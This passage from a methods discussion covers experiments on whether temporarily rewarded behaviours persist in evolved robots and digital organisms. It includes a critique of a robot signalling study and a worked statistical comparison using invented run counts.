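If removing the light lowers the score but removing the sensor does not, the light is affecting the robot in some way other than through the sensor. For example, it may be attracting other robots or lighting the walls for a camera.

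A fall in score can also be misleading. A sensor stuck at zero may put the network into a state it has never been in, and the robot may fail for reasons unrelated to the light. A less disruptive test replaces the sensor's readings with a recording from another trial. The recorded readings are normal but carry no information about the current trial, so a fall in score is better evidence that the robot was using that information.

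The robot may use a cue even if removing it leaves the score unchanged, because it may have two cues and need only one. Suppose it still finds the target in 90% of trials when either the light or the wall markings are removed, but in only 50% when both are removed. Testing each cue separately would suggest that neither matters.

Backups of this kind also affect what evolves. When Montes-Gonzalez gave the e-pucks a compass pointing to the food, their use of the signal disappeared. That condition had only one run, but this result would be expected if the signal no longer gave the robots any new information.

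### Founders with different pasts

Runs in the same arm can end differently because their populations already differed when the reward was removed, or because of chance afterwards. A design from microbiology separates these causes by starting several populations from each of several founders with different histories, all in the same new environment.

Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*, did this with *E. coli*. Twelve populations evolved on the sugar glucose for 2,000 generations. The team then took three clones from each, 36 in all, and let them evolve on another sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. The design yields three quantities:

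- Adaptation is the average change from the founders to their descendants.
- Chance is the spread among populations with the same founder.
- History is the spread among the averages for different founders, after subtracting the part that chance explains.

In an invented example, two founders score 2 and 4 when they arrive in the new environment. Three populations from the first founder end at 7, 8 and 9, and three from the second end at 9, 10 and 11. The average rises from 3 to 9, so adaptation is 6. Populations with the same founder have a variance of 1, so chance is √1 = 1. The founders' averages, 8 and 10, have a variance of 2. Chance contributes 1/3 to that variance (1 divided by the three populations in each average), so history is √(2 − 1/3) ≈ 1.3. The founders' starting scores had a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.4, so the effect of their pasts has hardly shrunk.

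In the bacteria, fitness ended up similar whatever the population's history. History had a more lasting effect on cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness. Travisano and colleagues speculated that a much longer history might leave effects that even strong selection couldn't erase.

*How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (Bundy, Ofria and Lenski, 2021) tested this idea by varying the length of the first phase. Ten populations evolved separately for 500,000 updates (the software's unit of time), or about 66,000 generations, in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. The researchers took the most common organism from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates, giving 30 founders.

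Each founder was used to start ten populations in each of two new environments. The 600 populations then evolved for another 100,000 updates. One environment kept the old rewards and added rewards for 38 new functions. The other rewarded only the new functions, so all the earlier rewards were removed at once.

| Rewards in the second phase | After the shortest first phase | After the longest first phase |
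|---|---|---|
| Old and new functions | Adaptation several times as large as history | History as large as adaptation, or slightly larger |
| New functions only | Adaptation larger than history | Adaptation still larger than history |

When only the new functions were rewarded, adaptation came to have a larger effect on fitness than history within a few thousand updates, even when the first phase had been five times as long as the second. The amount of adaptation hardly depended on the length of the first phase. The effect of history still grew with that length, so the first phase continued to influence fitness.

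When the old functions were still rewarded, a longer first phase was followed by less adaptation. This was partly because the founders started with higher fitness and had already made some of the available gains, so a smaller improvement does not mean a worse final result.

Genome length was under little selection and, unlike fitness, still reflected the founders' differences at the end in both environments. Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, had earlier found the same contrast in fitness, with history more prominent when the old and new environments were similar. In both kinds of environment, their populations quickly lost the ability to perform computations.

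Populations rewarded for one set of behaviours over a long period still adapted when only other behaviours were rewarded, which is mildly encouraging for temporary rewards. But Bundy and colleagues measured fitness and genome length, not how many of the old functions survived, so we can infer little from their results about whether any particular behaviour persists.

The design can also miss persistence, because its history component measures differences between founders. If every founder has the rewarded behaviour and every descendant keeps it, the history component for that behaviour is zero, even though persistence is perfect. Some founders therefore have to come from populations that never received the reward. The founders can also combine two kinds of history. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* put each of three recently evolved mutations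 separately into four natural strains of *E. coli*. With the unmodified strains, this made 16 founders, each with three populations in each of four environments. A robot experiment could combine each type of auxiliary reward with each of several durations.

### A signal that robots earned fitness for sending

In a second study from 2026, *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, Montes-Gonzalez examined whether a signal keeps its function when robots move from a simple grid world to a simulator with realistic physics. Two robots with separately evolved networks search for food. A robot that has reached the food can signal to its partner, which receives a number combining the sender's direction and distance. The fitness score has one large task reward and several auxiliary terms:

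| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Completing the episode successfully | 3,000,000, or 900,000 if the robots arrive too far apart in time |
| Getting closer to the food | 150,000 × net approach, at each decision |
| Moving towards a signalling partner more than towards the food | 20,000 |
| Signalling at the food while the partner is still away | 750 |
| Failing to signal there | −2,500 |
| Being stuck | −100 |
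| Moving away from an obstacle ahead, or towards it | 100, or −50 |

Montes-Gonzalez made the task reward much larger than the auxiliary rewards so that the auxiliary rewards would guide the search without competing with success. However, a robot earns the success reward once per episode and can earn auxiliary rewards at many of its roughly 133 decisions. Moving towards a signalling partner at 15 of those decisions would earn it 300,000 points, a tenth of the success reward. The guarantee for potential-based shaping also does not cover the social bonuses, however small, because they are not differences in a potential.

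Montes-Gonzalez does not report removing any of these terms. The final controllers came from an earlier run that continued for 150 more generations with the auxiliary terms in place. The bonus for approaching a signalling partner was 40 times its original value of 500. The only thing that faded to zero was a training rule that sometimes replaced a robot's choice to signal with a random movement. The study therefore tests whether a behaviour carries over to a new world, but not whether it persists after its reward is removed.

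Removing the reward for signalling would not have been enough to test persistence either, because a fixed rule makes a robot signal in 90% of its decisions when it is at the food, whatever its network outputs. Mutation can't damage this rule, so the signals would continue without the reward. In the e-puck study, Montes-Gonzalez warns that bonuses and forced signals make it hard to tell an evolved signal from an imposed one.

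The study switches the signal off, which is a good test of whether it matters. Over 500 episodes, one robot succeeded 49.8% of the time with the signal and 49.0% without it, and the other succeeded 71.2% of the time with it and 73.4% without it. Each difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the signal may still have helped or hurt slightly, but the robots clearly did not depend on it for most of their success. They also had an input giving the direction of the food, and the compass result suggests that this input alone could make the signal largely redundant for navigation.

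The signal may still help in a smaller way. In the longest episodes, stuck robots freed themselves at 12.2% of decisions when they heard a signal and 1.5% when they didn't. Montes-Gonzalez concludes that the signal gives local help to stuck robots. This evidence is weaker than the on-off test, because a robot hears a signal only after its partner has reached the food, so the two groups of decisions come from different situations. The 2,054 decisions with a signal also came from only 150 episodes and one evolved pair of controllers, so they are not independent, and the reported significance (p < 0.0001) overstates the strength of the evidence.

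The length of the test trials had a much larger effect than the signal. When Montes-Gonzalez raised the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 simulation steps, success rose from 15.7% to 52.7% for one robot and from 21.0% to 72.7% for the other. Comparisons between experimental arms should use a trial length fixed in advance, because controllers that look equally poor in short trials may differ in long ones.

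### Twenty runs in each arm

Suppose a designer tests a temporary reward for approaching a light, with 20 independent runs per arm and 850 generations per run. The designer removes the reward at generation 500. A run counts as having the behaviour if its final population goes to the light in at least 80% of test trials. All the numbers are invented.

| Arm | Runs that approach the light | Of these, runs whose task score falls without it | Average task score |
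|---|---|---|---|
| Never rewarded | 3 | 3 | 52 |
| Rewarded throughout | 16 | 10 | 63 |
| Reward withdrawn | 13 | 12 | 71 |

The first comparison is 13 runs out of 20 against 3 out of 20. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide 16 successes between two groups of 20 at least this unevenly. The probability of exactly 13 in the withdrawal arm is

C(20, 13) × C(20, 3) / C(40, 16) = 0.0014,

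where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Adding the probabilities of 14, 15 and 16 gives 0.0015, and doubling this to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives p = 0.003. The temporary reward therefore made a difference that was still there 350 generations after it ended.

The second comparison, 13 against 16, gives p = 0.48, but withdrawal may still have destroyed the behaviour in a large share of runs. The rate in the withdrawal arm is 15 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from about 42 points lower to 12 points higher. The test would have detected a loss at the usual 5% level only if the behaviour had persisted in 9 or fewer runs. If the true rate were 80% in both arms, showing that withdrawal lowers it by no more than 15 points would take about 110 runs per arm.

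Counting the runs that show the behaviour when the reward is withdrawn helps determine whether something maintained it afterwards. Suppose 17 runs in the withdrawal arm approached the light at generation 500. Five of them later lost the behaviour and one of the other three runs gained it, which leaves 13. If the behaviour had been neutral and decayed by 1% per generation without repair, on average fewer than one of the 17 would still have had it at the end. Twelve did, so something was maintaining it. In the light-removal test, the task score fell in 12 of the 13 runs that still approached the light, which suggests that the behaviour persisted because it helped with the task. In the arm with the permanent reward, six of the 16 runs that approached the light gained no task benefit from it, and probably kept doing so because the bonus still rewarded it.

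Suppose the task scores have a standard deviation of 12 between runs in every arm. The difference between two arms' averages then has a standard error of 12 × √(2/20) = 3.8. The withdrawal arm beats the arm without rewards by 19 points (t = 5.0, p < 0.0001) and the arm with permanent rewards by 8 points (t = 2.1, p = 0.04). With four tests in all, a simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by four, to 0.0125. The 8-point lead does not meet this threshold, so it justifies more runs but is not yet established.

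Testing only the best run in each arm would hide most of this. If 15% of runs without the reward evolve the behaviour, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 20 such runs will. The best run in every arm might then go to the light, and the reward would appear to make no difference.

A designer who stopped at generation 500 would report 17 successes out of 20 but would know only that the reward worked while it lasted. The designer would learn little more by stopping ten generations later, because even a neutral behaviour would hardly have decayed by then.

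It is also a mistake to count controllers as runs. If each population has 100 controllers that all behave alike, 13 runs against 16 becomes 1,300 controllers against 1,600, and a loss that could easily be due to chance seems certain. Bundy and colleagues avoided this when they tested whether the length of the first phase mattered more in one environment than in the other. They reduced their 600 populations to one number for each of the ten original lineages. All ten showed a difference in the same direction, which would happen by chance once in 512 experiments (p = 0.002).

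Unequal effort between arms can produce a difference in results or hide one. If the arm without the auxiliary reward stops at generation 500 while the withdrawal arm continues to 850, the extra 350 generations may explain the result. Tuning also counts as effort, so a designer who tries 30 weights for the auxiliary reward and reports the best should use as many trial runs to tune the mutation rate, or another setting, in the arm without that reward.

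Experimenters are often tempted to end a failing arm early. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the training of a tool-using language model. The run without auxiliary rewards collapsed into excessive tool use, and the experimenters stopped it at around step 600. The collapse is good evidence that the auxiliary rewards were preventing something harmful at that stage. But the run might have recovered later, since one of the Capture the Flag runs improved after a very slow start.
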